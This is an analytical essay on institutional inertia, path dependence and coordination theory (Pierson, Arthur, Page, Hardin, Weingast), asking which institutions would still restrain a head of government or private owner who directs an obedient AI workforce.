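# Path dependence and institutional inertia: what would still restrain those who control advanced AI

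## What institutional inertia is and whom it might restrain

Institutional inertia is the tendency of an institution to stay as it is after the conditions that produced it have changed. France, for example, has a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council because of its standing at the end of the Second World War, though governments designing the Council today would probably not give it one. Scholars explain such cases in two main ways. On one view, institutions last because people have invested in them, expect others to follow them, or cannot assemble the majorities needed to change them. On the rival view, institutions only reflect the power of those they favour, and they last as long as that power does.

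Which view is right matters for predicting what would still restrain those who control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A president who wants to ignore a court ruling needs officials who will go along with it, and a company owner who wants to break the law needs employees who will do the work. Some of those people refuse, resign or report what they have seen. A ruler or owner with AI that could do the same work would need fewer officials or employees. Some institutions might then stop restraining such a person while others continued to, depending on what had made them last.

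### Text, compliance and effects

In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". He included formal constraints such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as norms and conventions, and how people enforce both. In the plainer wording used below, an institution is a lasting set of rules, formal or informal, that governs how people in a society or organisation act. North distinguished institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations such as a senate, a firm or a trade union, which are the players. Someone can therefore own or command an organisation outright without controlling the rules under which it operates.

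A rule can persist in its text, in people's compliance with it, or in its effects, and often one of these lasts while another changes. For example, a minimum wage set at a fixed amount of money may remain law for twenty years, with every employer paying it, while inflation removes most of its value. Political scientists call this "drift", meaning that a rule's effects change because circumstances changed while the rule stayed the same.

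The opposite can also happen, when a law changes but its effects largely survive. *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) takes the southern United States as its main example. Before the Civil War, the South had an economy of cotton and slave labour, and its income per head was about 70 per cent of the national level. The war ended slavery, and freed slaves gained the vote. Yet the pre-war elite kept political control, particularly after the last Northern troops left in 1877. It blocked the distribution of land to former slaves and used literacy tests and poll taxes to take away their vote. The economy that emerged was again low-wage, low-education and repressive, and as late as the 1940s income per head was only about half the national level.

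In the same history, Southern states evaded the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny the vote on grounds of race, for most of a century while it remained in the Constitution. Acemoglu and Robinson chose the South because it fits their argument unusually well, so the case doesn't show how often effects outlive laws. It does show that an unchanged text is weak evidence that a law is being obeyed. Whether an institution would restrain a ruler depends on compliance, because a constitution that nobody amends has a great deal of inertia but restrains no one if nobody obeys it.

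### Broad and narrow path dependence

Much of the literature on inertia uses the term path dependence, which has two senses. The political scientist Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) compares them. In the broad sense, which comes from William Sewell, path dependence means that earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. Suppose a group has organised 40 per cent of its potential members. That is a decline if the figure used to be 100 per cent and growth if it used to be 10, so the group's past matters, but nothing in the example makes its position hard to change. The broad sense even includes cases where an earlier event matters because it provoked a reaction in the opposite direction.

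Margaret Levi proposed the narrow sense of path dependence, in which "the costs of reversal are very high" once a country has started down a track. She preferred the image of a tree to that of a path, because a climber can move between branches but tends to follow the first one. Pierson adopted this sense and tied it to increasing returns, a process in which an option becomes more beneficial relative to its alternatives as more people use it.

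His reason was that the broad sense often amounts to little more than the claim that history matters. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, which treats path dependence as only one source of institutional change among several, adds that stretching the term has led researchers to diagnose path dependence too often, in institutions that change or persist for other reasons. Not everyone accepts the narrower sense. In a definition reproduced in *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), the sociologist James Mahoney says that a path-dependent sequence begins with a contingent event, one that prior conditions cannot explain, and then unfolds in a nearly deterministic way. Pierson conceded that nobody can finally settle such disputes over definition and asked only that researchers say which sense they mean.

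The narrow sense suits the present question better, because a restraint has to attach some loss to a course of action. An institution may owe everything to its history, yet a ruler could still abandon it at no loss. Path dependence will therefore mean a process in which each step along a path raises the switching cost, which is what must be spent or given up to leave that path. Inertia is the wider term. A constitution that requires a two-thirds vote for amendment is as hard to amend in its first year as in its hundredth, so the voting rule can produce inertia without path dependence.

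### Critical junctures and what follows them

Scholars of institutions call the beginning of a path a critical juncture. According to Capoccia's *Critical Junctures*, the many definitions of the term share the idea that events in the distant past, usually concentrated in a short period, have a crucial effect on outcomes much later. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) defines a critical juncture more exactly, as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome under study than before or afterwards. The period must be short compared with the process it starts, so a decade could be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one a year later.

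By this definition, a juncture need not produce any change. Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier had earlier defined a juncture as a period of significant change. Capoccia and Kelemen object that leaders sometimes consider a real alternative and reject it, and that a researcher who ignores those cases gets a biased sample. A juncture is also specific to a particular institution, so a crisis that remakes a country's party system may leave its type of regime unchanged.

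Capoccia and Kelemen also disagree with economists about who decides the outcome at a juncture. They argue that the choices of powerful people usually matter more than small random events. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers settle on one side of the road through a run of small accidents, such as a dog in the way or the placing of a traffic light. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in much of Europe, governments decided which side to use. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and elsewhere.

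Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, argue that AI will be another critical juncture. Their model is the Black Death, as described in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*. The plague killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population and drove up wages. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to cap workers' pay, and serfdom grew stronger there, while feudalism weakened in western Europe, where lords did not cap pay. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to widen differences between countries' institutions in a similar way.

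The comparison is plausible but incomplete. Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish a juncture from a tipping point, where a cause that has been building for a long time crosses a threshold, and steady improvement in AI might well produce a tipping point. One would also have to consider each institution separately, because AI could loosen the working rules of a civil service within a few years without changing the procedure for amending the constitution.

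After a juncture has closed, an institution can persist even if its original cause disappears. Acemoglu and Robinson list the usual explanations from economics. People learn conventions from those around them and make investments that a change would destroy. Where each person gains by doing what the others do, leaving an arrangement also requires many people to move together, which seldom happens. Pierson adds that those who make the rules can use them to gain more power, and that designers deliberately make institutions hard to change because they expect rivals to govern after them. His examples are the European Union's unanimity requirements and the multiple supermajorities needed to amend the United States Constitution.

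The investments that tie people to an institution bear on whether they should leave it, as Pierson points out. They go on yielding benefits while the institution lasts, and anyone who left would have to make new investments before an alternative worked as well. This distinguishes them from "sunk costs", a term economists keep for money that nobody can recover and that should have no bearing on the next decision.

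### Two controllers of advanced AI

Institutions also rest on power, which Acemoglu and Robinson divide into two kinds. Political institutions, such as constitutions and electoral systems, allocate de jure power. De facto power comes from wealth, arms or organisation, and people exercise it by acting together, by lobbying and bribery, or by brute force. After the Civil War, freed slaves briefly held de jure power in the South, but the old elite kept de facto power because it controlled economic resources and was better able to organise. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) presents a later model that shows how a group can offset part or all of a loss of de jure power by investing in de facto power.

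Here, a controller of advanced AI is a person or small group directing AI that can do most of the work now done by employees, officials or soldiers. Such AI would give its controller de facto power that depends much less than earlier forms on persuading or paying other people. Two cases need separate treatment. Both assume that the AI does what its controller orders, which favours the controller.

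Institutional inertia might restrain a head of government with an AI workforce. She already has de jure power to issue orders, appoint ministers and spend what the legislature grants. The rules that restrain her are largely those of her own office, which require her to obey the courts and to leave after losing an election. At present she acts through civil servants, police and soldiers, any of whom can refuse. If AI did their work, she would keep her legal right to command but depend much less on people's obedience.

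The other is a private owner of AI, who has property rights over a firm but no public authority. Pierson observes that people with such rights are generally in a strong position to remake their organisations as they choose, because lines of authority in a firm are clear, whereas political institutions resist change. An owner who answers to a board or to other shareholders has less freedom, so the hard case is an owner who answers to neither. Even today, inertia inside the firm would restrain him very little. The main restraints come from courts, regulators and tax authorities, backed by the police, and from the suppliers and customers he trades with. AI could let him do without employees, but it would not by itself give him the right to command anyone, and he would still have to deal with officials.

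AI systems in late 2026 fall short of what either case supposes. Nagar and Eaves cite a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the length of software task AI can complete doubles every seven months, but that figure is out of date. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Its "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (September 2026) reported that over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks by OpenAI's research agents had still needed human intervention. This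 evidence does not establish that AI could run a tax office or an army unaided.

### Who has to act

For each explanation of why institutions last, we need to know who must do what for that source of inertia to stop someone, and whether that takes many people, a few or none.

A constitution might require two-thirds of the legislature to agree before a president can serve a longer term. If the president asks for the change, a little over a third of the members can stop her by voting no, which is part of their ordinary job. If she stays in office without asking, the clause stops her only if judges, officials, soldiers and perhaps crowds in the street refuse to treat her as president. That takes many more people, and they run a risk by refusing.

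A controller may also leave an institution alone because dismantling it would hurt her. If she needs the revenue from the tax system, she has a reason to keep it even when nobody objects, so no one else has to act to restrain her. But that reason lasts only as long as dismantling the system would hurt her, and AI might reduce the harm. Where restraint depends on many people refusing to cooperate, AI that does their work may take away their chance to refuse. A few legislators or judges keep their votes whatever happens to the civil service, though a ruler may find it easier to bribe or frighten a few people than a great many.

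Sorting the causes of persistence by how many people must act is this report's own approach. Pierson, as well as Acemoglu and Robinson, group them by mechanism. A single mechanism can fall into different groups here, because it may depend on many people when the controller is a president and on very few when he owns a firm.

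## Increasing returns: why an established institution grows costly to leave

An institution is often easy to abandon in its first year but very hard to abandon fifty years later, even if its rules haven't changed. Political scientists usually explain this by increasing returns. Pierson illustrates the idea with a mathematical model called a Pólya urn, which he takes from Brian Arthur's work on technology.

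### The Pólya urn

A large urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is two-thirds. If the first three draws are all red, the urn holds four red balls and one black, and the chance of red rises to 80 per cent.

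After many draws the share of red balls settles down, but it may settle anywhere between almost none and almost all. Pierson notes that a hundred runs would probably give a hundred different results. Early draws have by far the most influence, which we can measure by comparing the share of red balls after a red draw with the share after a black one. For the first draw the difference is 33 percentage points, since the share is either two-thirds or one-third. For the tenth draw it is about 8 points, for the hundredth about 1 point, and for the thousandth about a tenth of a point. Later draws do not, on average, undo these differences, because the expected share of red at any later time equals the present share. If the first draw is red, red has a three in four chance of ending up in the majority.

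However, Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence* that the order of the draws has no effect of its own. Three reds followed by a black leave four red balls and two black in the urn, and so does a black followed by three reds. Each sequence also has a one in twenty chance of occurring. An early red draw is influential because it makes later reds more likely, but anyone who knows how many balls of each colour are in the urn learns nothing more from the order in which they arrived. Page calls such a process "phat-dependent" ("phat" is an anagram of "path") and thinks that historians usually mean something stronger by path dependence.

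### Arthur's model of adoption

Unlike the urn, which has no people in it, Arthur's model of competing technologies can show why someone would go along with an arrangement they dislike. He set it out in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Economists usually cite the version published in 1989, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

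People arrive one at a time, and each must choose option A or option B for good. R-users naturally prefer A and S-users naturally prefer B, and each new arrival is equally likely to be of either type. Both options improve as more people choose them. If n(A) and n(B) are the numbers who have already chosen each option, the payoffs might be:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| R-user | 10 + n(A) | 8 + n(B) |
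| S-user | 8 + n(A) | 10 + n(B) |

An S-user who arrives first would get 10 from B or 8 from A, so she picks B. If four people have already chosen A and one has chosen B, she would get 12 from A or 11 from B, so she picks A against her own taste. S-users pick A when 8 + n(A) is greater than 10 + n(B), that is, when A leads by more than 2. R-users prefer A anyway, so everyone then chooses A and its lead keeps growing. Economists call this lock-in, and it can happen to B in the same way.

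Here the order of arrival matters. Suppose three R-users and three S-users have yet to arrive. If the R-users arrive first, A leads by three, the S-users choose A too, and A ends up with all six. If the S-users arrive first, B gets all six. If the two types alternate, each option gets three users and either could still win.

Until lock-in, A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability, assuming that someone who would gain equally from both options follows her natural taste. A's chance of winning is one-half at the start, two-thirds once it leads by one, and five-sixths once it leads by two. The contest lasts nine arrivals on average, but much longer if each extra user adds less to an option's payoff. An article by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, also called *Path Dependence*, uses a table in which an option gains one point for every ten users. A then has to lead by more than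 20 to win, and if the payoffs rise smoothly, the contest lasts 441 arrivals on average.

The model also shows how the cost of leaving grows. Under the payoffs above, if A has 30 users and B has 5, an S-user gets 38 from A and 15 from B, so a government would have to pay her more than 23 to choose B. If A has 100 users and B still has 5, it would have to pay her more than 93. At the beginning, a payment of 3 would have been enough to win over an R-user. Arthur adds that subsidies are a poor way to keep both options in use, because a small subsidy has no effect on the excluded option and a large one drives out the dominant option.

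People can also end up with the worse option. In another version of the model, which Puffert reproduces, everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains one point for every ten users, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains three points for every ten. Each person chooses the option that is worth more when she arrives, so everyone picks A. After 90 people have done so, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all picked it instead.

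Arthur deliberately kept the model simple. Nobody in it can wait, consider what later arrivals will do, or own and promote an option. He also found that both options can survive if extra users stop adding benefits early enough. The model is further limited for studying institutions because its users choose once and never reconsider. It explains why newcomers join an arrangement that is already popular, but a ruler or an owner who thinks of leaving an institution is already inside it and would have to give up whatever she and others have built on it.

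### Set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations

Arthur identified four conditions that produce increasing returns, and a land registry could have all of them. Setting up the registry is expensive because someone has to survey every plot, but recording each later sale costs very little. Clerks and lawyers get faster as they learn its procedures. A registered title also becomes more useful as more banks, buyers and courts rely on the register, which is a coordination effect. Finally, a buyer who expects a rival register to fail will not use it, and if enough buyers expect this, it does fail. Arthur called this condition adaptive expectations.

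North argued in a 1990 book that all four conditions apply to institutions as well as to technologies. Pierson reports that North thought the effect was greatest in a web of institutions that make one another more useful. In the registry example, mortgage lending, property tax and inheritance law might all depend on the same records, so a government that replaced the registry would have to change all three too.

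North used increasing returns to explain why poor countries do not simply copy the institutions of rich ones, although standard economic theory suggests they would. People adapt to the rules they live under, and if those rules reward piracy, they invest in becoming good pirates. A bad institution can therefore become as hard to leave as a good one. This also applies to institutions that protect rulers. Officials who paid for their posts and expect to recoup the money in bribes have an investment in corruption, and they will resist a reformer for much the same reason that honest officials might resist a tyrant.

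Pierson sees the same process in the differences between rich countries. Despite decades of growing trade, the advanced economies have kept quite different core institutions, and firms in each have developed strategies to suit them. He admits that researchers had described these differences better than they had explained them. The persistence fits North's theory, but it would also fit other explanations, such as voters in different countries wanting different things.

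### Why politics is more prone to increasing returns than markets

Pierson thinks increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets, and often harder to reverse. In a market, a worker with an annoying boss can look for another job, and an inventor with a good product can sell it without first persuading everyone else. In politics, what people get depends mostly on what others do. A new party needs many supporters before it achieves anything, and coming second may bring nothing, so people tend to put their effort where they expect others to put theirs. Laws also apply to everyone in a territory, including those who object. People plan their training, businesses and savings around these laws.

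Politics is also harder to learn from. A firm can look at its prices and profits, but a bad policy may take years to show its effects, and even then people may disagree about which of many policies was to blame. Pierson cites research finding that people in such conditions tend to accept information that fits what they already believe and filter out the rest. Political beliefs can therefore become entrenched much as institutions do.

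Pierson also counts authority as a source of increasing returns, though neither Arthur nor North lists it. People who have used the rules to gain power can then change those rules, and a small advantage may grow until opponents give up challenging it openly. This source has to be treated separately here because it works in the ruler's favour. If a president appoints the judges who hear complaints against her, each appointment makes her harder to remove and does nothing to restrain her.

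Markets also have ways of correcting mistakes that politics mostly lacks. Competitors can drive an inefficient firm into bankruptcy, but a political institution rarely has a rival ready to replace it. Investors can profit from a project that pays off in twenty years, while a politician who faces an election in two years has little reason to care about it. She would face the drawbacks of a change at once, and her successors would get the benefits. Supermajority requirements and similar rules make change even harder.

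Unlike markets, governments can order everyone to change at the same time, as the British government did when it enacted a move to metric units. Pierson regards this as a modest exception, since the switching costs were low and the main difficulty was getting people to move together. He doubts that governments will often manage it where the costs are high. The exception still matters here because a head of government has this power, which a private owner lacks. Her decree can remove much of the difficulty of coordinating a change, but she would still have to pay for new skills and equipment.

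Pierson cites a count by the political scientist Theda Skocpol as evidence that organisations last. She looked for every US voluntary association that had ever enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that for associations open to only one sex, and found 58 since the 1830s. At the time of her 1999 study, 26 were still above the threshold, and 16 of those had reached it by the 1940s. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above it for at least fifty years and 10 were still above it.

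These organisations lasted a long time, given that people can leave them whenever they like. But we cannot tell from the count why members stayed, and some associations may have lasted simply because they kept offering something people wanted. Skocpol also counted only associations that had already become very large, and more than half of them had since dropped below the threshold. Some of those were still big, however, so the figures understate how many survived.

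### Past investments and the people who defend them

Pierson does not count people's past investments in an institution as sunk costs, because those investments continue to yield benefits. Suppose a clerk knows a filing system that lets her produce work worth 10 a year. A better system would let her produce 12 a year, but learning it would cost 30. If she has ten years left to work, staying with the old system is worth 100 and changing is worth 120 minus 30, or 90, so she should stay. A newcomer who also has ten years to work, but must spend 30 to learn either system, should choose the better one, because it is worth 90 to him and the old one only 70.

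What the clerk paid for her training does not affect the calculation. With twenty years left to work, she should change, since she would get 210 from the better system and 200 from the old one. The same investment can therefore hold back someone with few working years left but not someone with many, which is also why Pierson's point about politicians' short horizons matters.

A pay-as-you-go pension scheme creates the same problem for a whole country. Each generation of workers pays the pensions of the generation before it. Suppose all generations are the same size, and each pays in 100 while working and gets 100 in retirement. The scheme is easy to introduce, because the first pensioners receive 100 without having paid anything.

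Now suppose that a later generation wants to switch to a funded scheme, in which workers save for their own retirement, and that savings of 100 grow to 150 by the time they retire. The generation that switches has to save 100 for itself and still pay 100 to its parents, who paid for their own parents' pensions and are too old to start saving. It pays 200 and gets back 150. Under the old scheme it would have paid 100 and got back 100, so switching leaves it worse off by 50. Every later generation pays 100 and gets back 150.

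The government can shift this cost to other people but cannot get rid of it. If it stops paying the parents, they bear the whole loss. If it borrows 100 to pay them, each later generation pays 50 in interest at the rate of return in this example, which is as much as it would have gained from the change.

The cost also rises as the scheme gets older. After one year a government could refund everyone's contributions fairly cheaply. After forty years nearly every adult has a record of contributions, and many will have saved less of their own money because they expected a pension.

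This gives many people a reason to defend the scheme. A woman of 60 who has paid in for forty years would lose a large and definite sum if the government closed it. A worker of 20 might gain from the change, but only decades later, and many of those who would gain have not been born. The older group is likely to put more effort into voting and organising, and politicians who expect this will leave pensions alone. Pierson quotes an unusually frank reply from David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director. When an adviser asked him in 1981 to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the American public pension scheme, Stockman said he did not want to waste "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" in 2010.

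Employer-provided health insurance in the United States gained supporters in a similar way. According to Page's summary of a history by the political scientist Jacob Hacker, wage controls during the Second World War stopped American firms from attracting workers with higher pay but allowed them to offer better benefits, so some began to provide health insurance. Unions and workers came to expect and depend on it, which led more and more employers to provide it.

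People who depend on a policy in this way can restrain a ruler only if they can make her share their loss. In Arthur's model, anyone who picks the unpopular option bears the loss herself. A head of government who closes a pension scheme keeps her own pension, or would hardly notice losing it. But she may lose the next election, or workers who no longer trust her promises may try to avoid paying tax. If neither would hurt her, even an enormous loss to the country may not restrain her. A private owner, by contrast, pays directly if his own staff have to learn a new system.

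### Whether people stay stuck with a worse option

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that people stay with a worse option when they could do better. In a 1995 article, which both Pierson and Puffert discuss, they argue that much of what people call path dependence is harmless or unavoidable. Sometimes the alternative would have been no better. Sometimes it would have been better, but nobody could have known this at the time, or changing now would cost more than it was worth. They count a result as a real failure only if people could have improved on it with what they knew, and they think markets make such failures rare. For example, in the version of Arthur's model where everyone ends up with the worse option, a firm that owned B could have sold it below cost to the first users and raised the price later.

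Much of this debate has been about the QWERTY keyboard. According to the economist Paul David, QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. David thought this had shut out a better design, the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, and Arthur repeated a report that typists were 35 per cent faster on the Dvorak.

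Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Puffert recounts that they showed the experiments behind the most dramatic claims for Dvorak were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. But they did not answer David's point about the typing schools, so it remains unclear whether QWERTY won by accident. Even so, Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, report that many economists and business textbooks almost take the original story for granted.

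But the argument is about efficiency, and a restraint does not have to be inefficient. The experiments that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer suggest that it could never pay to retrain a QWERTY typist on Dvorak. This switching cost keeps typists on QWERTY whether or not it was originally the right choice. Similarly, the cost of leaving an institution can hold back a ruler even if the institution is the best one available.

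The BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?* points out that phones and computers now let anyone switch to Dvorak without persuading an employer or a typing school to do the same. Most people have stayed with QWERTY even though the need to coordinate has largely gone. The remaining obstacles are the trouble of learning new habits and perhaps a suspicion that the gain would be small.

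Pierson has two replies to Liebowitz and Margolis. The first is that policymakers may have nothing to learn from an unavoidable mistake, but social scientists still want to explain why a country went one way and not another. The second is that the remedies Liebowitz and Margolis describe hardly exist for institutions. Nobody can patent a constitution, or raise venture capital for a better court system and then collect the profits. Financial markets need property rights and courts to function, so they cannot correct those institutions. Puffert adds that supporters of path dependence mostly had in mind cases where people could not foresee how the options would turn out.

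The case for lock-in would be weaker if people in experiments reliably escaped from worse options, but the results so far conflict. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had subjects choose between two competing platforms, one of them inferior. In sixty runs, the subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform, according to the result quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). A summary by their university, HKUST (2010), says this was true even when that platform had a substantial head start. *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012) repeated the experiment and got the same result. But the result disappeared after a seemingly innocent change, which raised what players earned from combinations of choices that nobody would settle on. Subjects then moved to the better platform less reliably, although it was no less attractive than before.

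Whether people leave a worse option therefore seems to depend on the details of the situation. It was also clear in the experiments which platform was worse, but people comparing two constitutions or two pension schemes may never agree on which is worse. No participant had spent a career learning to use the worse platform, either.

### Page's objection

Page accepts that history can have lasting effects, but he uses two more urn models to show that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

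One urn starts with a red, a maroon, a green and a brown ball. Drawing red adds a maroon ball, and drawing maroon adds a red one. Green and brown work the same way. No colour has increasing returns, since drawing red on the first turn lowers the chance of red from one in four to one in five. But if we count red and maroon as one colour and green and brown as another, we have an ordinary Pólya urn, which can settle at any proportion. Red and maroon support each other, much like the institutions in North's web, so this part of Page's argument corrects North's vocabulary more than his theory.

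The other urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown. A maroon draw adds one ball of each colour, and a brown draw adds a number of brown balls that grows every round. Both colours have increasing returns, since drawing maroon first raises maroon's share from one-third to two-fifths, and drawing brown first raises brown's share from two-thirds to four-fifths. But brown always takes over eventually because its returns are much stronger.

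Page thinks petrol cars would win almost every time if we could run history again. Steam, electric and petrol cars all became cheaper and more useful as more people bought them, but drivers could carry petrol in a can, and most Americans lived in the country, far from an electricity supply. Arthur had suggested that steam might have been better if engineers had developed it properly, and that petrol won because of a small lead in the late 1890s. Nobody can rerun the contest, so finding increasing returns in a historical case does not settle whether the outcome could have been different.

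In Page's view, lasting effects of history usually come from choices that hinder one another. Suppose people were happy to own two typewriters with different keyboards, and buying one did not make the other less useful. QWERTY's popularity would then not hurt its rival, and in the long run both could sell as well as they would have anyway. History has a lasting effect because money, time and attention are limited, so choosing one keyboard leaves less of them for the other.

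A ruler who can afford to keep the old police force while building a new one does not have to dismantle the old one first. She can let it shrink as the new one grows. Increasing returns restrain her more when the old and new institutions cannot coexist, for instance because there is money for only one, or because two courts cannot both have the final say.

Page also warns against assuming that an effect is permanent because it is visible now. If a process has a limited number of possible states, fixed chances of moving between them, and some route from every state to every other, then its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it began. Anyone who claims that an institution is permanently locked in has to show that one of these conditions fails. But a restraint can matter without being permanent, since an arrangement that takes thirty years to leave would frustrate most people who hold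 power.

### Where the costs lie

An institution is hard to leave partly because of what people know how to do and what they expect of each other. Skills are slow to replace, because someone has to train each person or wait for a new generation. Expectations can hold just as firmly, but they may collapse in days once people hear that others are giving up on the old arrangement. Skills and expectations both give ordinary people some influence over a ruler. If she needs clerks who know the tax system, they can refuse to learn another one or refuse to work at all.

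Leaving an institution also means that someone has to replace equipment, convert records, and honour, renegotiate or break contracts. Puffert considers durable equipment the least interesting cause of path dependence, because it holds people back only until it wears out. Equipment that has to fit together can hold them back much longer. The standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches comes from horse-drawn coal wagons near Newcastle, and engineers have mostly preferred something wider. Over half of the world's railway routes still use the standard gauge, though none of the gauge-specific equipment of the early nineteenth century survives in service. Railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones.

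Replacing most institutions involves both kinds of cost. A government that replaced its land registry would have to retrain clerks and convert the records, and AI that did the clerks' work might remove the first cost but not the second. A pension scheme has little equipment to replace, and closing it would require hardly any new skills. The cost of closing it comes almost entirely from the promises it has made, which are written down in contribution records and which people rely on in planning for old age. A ruler can escape that cost by breaking the promises, unless someone can make her keep them.

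## Coordination: why people follow a rule that others follow

It usually takes many people to punish a ruler who breaks her promises to pensioners, and each of them has to guess whether the others will act. A tax official who refuses an unlawful order alone will probably lose his job, but if every tax official refuses, the order fails, and the government can hardly dismiss them all. Unlike the users in Arthur's model, officials and soldiers choose again every day, and they can all change their minds in the same week.

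### A constitution as a convention

"Why a Constitution?", a 1989 chapter by the political theorist Russell Hardin, argues that a constitution works more like the rule about which side of the road to drive on than like a contract. Once everyone else keeps right, a driver keeps right for her own safety, even if she would have preferred the left. Hardin rejected the common description of a constitution as a contract among citizens, or between citizens and their government. Each party to an ordinary contract would gain by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back, so both rely on a court to enforce the deal. No outside court can enforce a constitution, since the judges who interpret it get their own authority from it. Most people living under the United States Constitution also never agreed to it.

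Hardin (2014), in *Social Yes; Contract No*, describes the founding of a constitution as a massive act of coordination. If the constitution lasts for a while, conventions grow up around it and block the alternatives. People may then do better by accepting the rules even if they dislike them. Ordeshook, in *Constitutional stability*, credits Hardin with this idea and thinks it better explains how constitutions become self-enforcing, meaning that people have reason to follow them even when no outside power compels them to.

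Hardin adds that someone who goes against a convention often suffers for it without anyone having to punish them. If a town clerk registered marriages under a constitution of his own, banks, courts and couples would ignore his certificates.

Hardin's argument fits a clerk better than a head of government. If a president ignores her term limit and clerks, banks and police keep treating her as president, she loses nothing. Officials normally follow two conventions, obeying the president and obeying the constitution, and the two rarely conflict. When she breaks the constitution, each official has to guess which convention the others will follow. Hardin's argument explains why an official would not want to guess differently from everyone else, but it can't be used to predict which convention they will all follow.

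### A ruler and two groups of citizens

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) uses game theory to ask when citizens can stop a ruler from violating their rights. In his game, a ruler can violate the rights of either of two groups. Each group then decides whether to resist, and the ruler loses power only if both groups resist.

An example with made-up numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose the ruler seizes property from A, so that A loses 3 and she gains 3. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance works. If both groups resist, A keeps its property and the ruler loses her office, which is worth 5 to her. Each cell below gives the results for the ruler, A and B, in that order, compared with a year in which she respects everyone's rights and nobody resists.

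| | B stays out | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A gives in | 3, −3, 0 | 3, −3, −1 |
| A resists | 3, −4, 0 | −5, −1, −1 |

The ruler has taken property worth 3 from A. A should resist only if B will too, because its loss then falls from 3 to 1, while resisting alone would raise it to 4. But B loses 1 less by staying out, whatever A does. A can work this out, so it gives in and the ruler keeps the property. She can make B's support more certain by giving it 1 of the 3 she took, which leaves her 2.

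B has a reason to help if it might be the next victim. Suppose that joint resistance now would deter the ruler for good, but that if B stays out, A will not help B later. Helping costs B 1. If q is the chance that the ruler would later take 3 from B, staying out costs B 3q on average, so B should help when q is greater than one-third. If the ruler is offering B a share of 1, helping costs B 2 in all, and q has to be greater than two-thirds. (If B cares less about later losses than present ones, q has to be higher still.)

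The ruler can therefore exploit A for years if she always favours B, because B then has little fear of being next. Weingast treats policing rights as an asymmetric coordination problem, which citizens find hard to solve without some central arrangement. In his view, a democracy is stable only when it is in officials' own interest to respect the limits on their power.

With a clear constitutional limit on the ruler, both groups know which acts to resist. The limit also makes an attack on one group's rights a breach of a rule that protects the other. If group B lets the ruler violate group A's rights, B can no longer expect A to defend B's rights.

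Weingast applies his argument to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II, with Tory support, moved against the Whigs, who had tried to keep his Catholic brother James from the throne. As king, James II offended the Tories too, by giving Catholics positions that Tories regarded as their own. Leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to invade in 1688, and James fled. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a monarch must not do, such as raising money without Parliament's consent.

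The events fit the game well, because the Tories changed sides once they were victims themselves. The events are weaker evidence that the written list restrained later monarchs. Those monarchs also needed Parliament to fund their wars, so they would have had a reason to behave even without the list.

### The odds a resister needs

In the table, A's better choice depends on p, the chance that B joins. If A gives in, it loses 3 for certain. If A resists, it loses 1, plus the same 3 if B does not join, so its average loss is 1 + 3(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. Resisting therefore has the smaller average loss when p is greater than one-third.

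People will resist only if the chance of success exceeds the penalty for resisting divided by the loss that success would prevent. If the ruler doubles the penalty from 1 to 2, the required chance rises to two-thirds. If she raises it to 3, nobody who cares only about these losses will resist, even if success is certain. She can also take less at a time. If she seizes 1.5 instead of 3 and keeps the original penalty, the required chance is again two-thirds, so she may get away with several small violations where people would have resisted one large one.

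The calculation also shows how a clear limit helps the groups coordinate. Suppose the ruler imposes a new charge, and each group thinks there is only a one in four chance that the other considers it illegal. Neither will resist, even if both do consider it illegal. A constitution that plainly forbids such charges could raise that chance well above one-third. Each group would also have to know that the other knows it objects. If A is sure that B objects but suspects that B doesn't know A objects, A should expect B not to resist.

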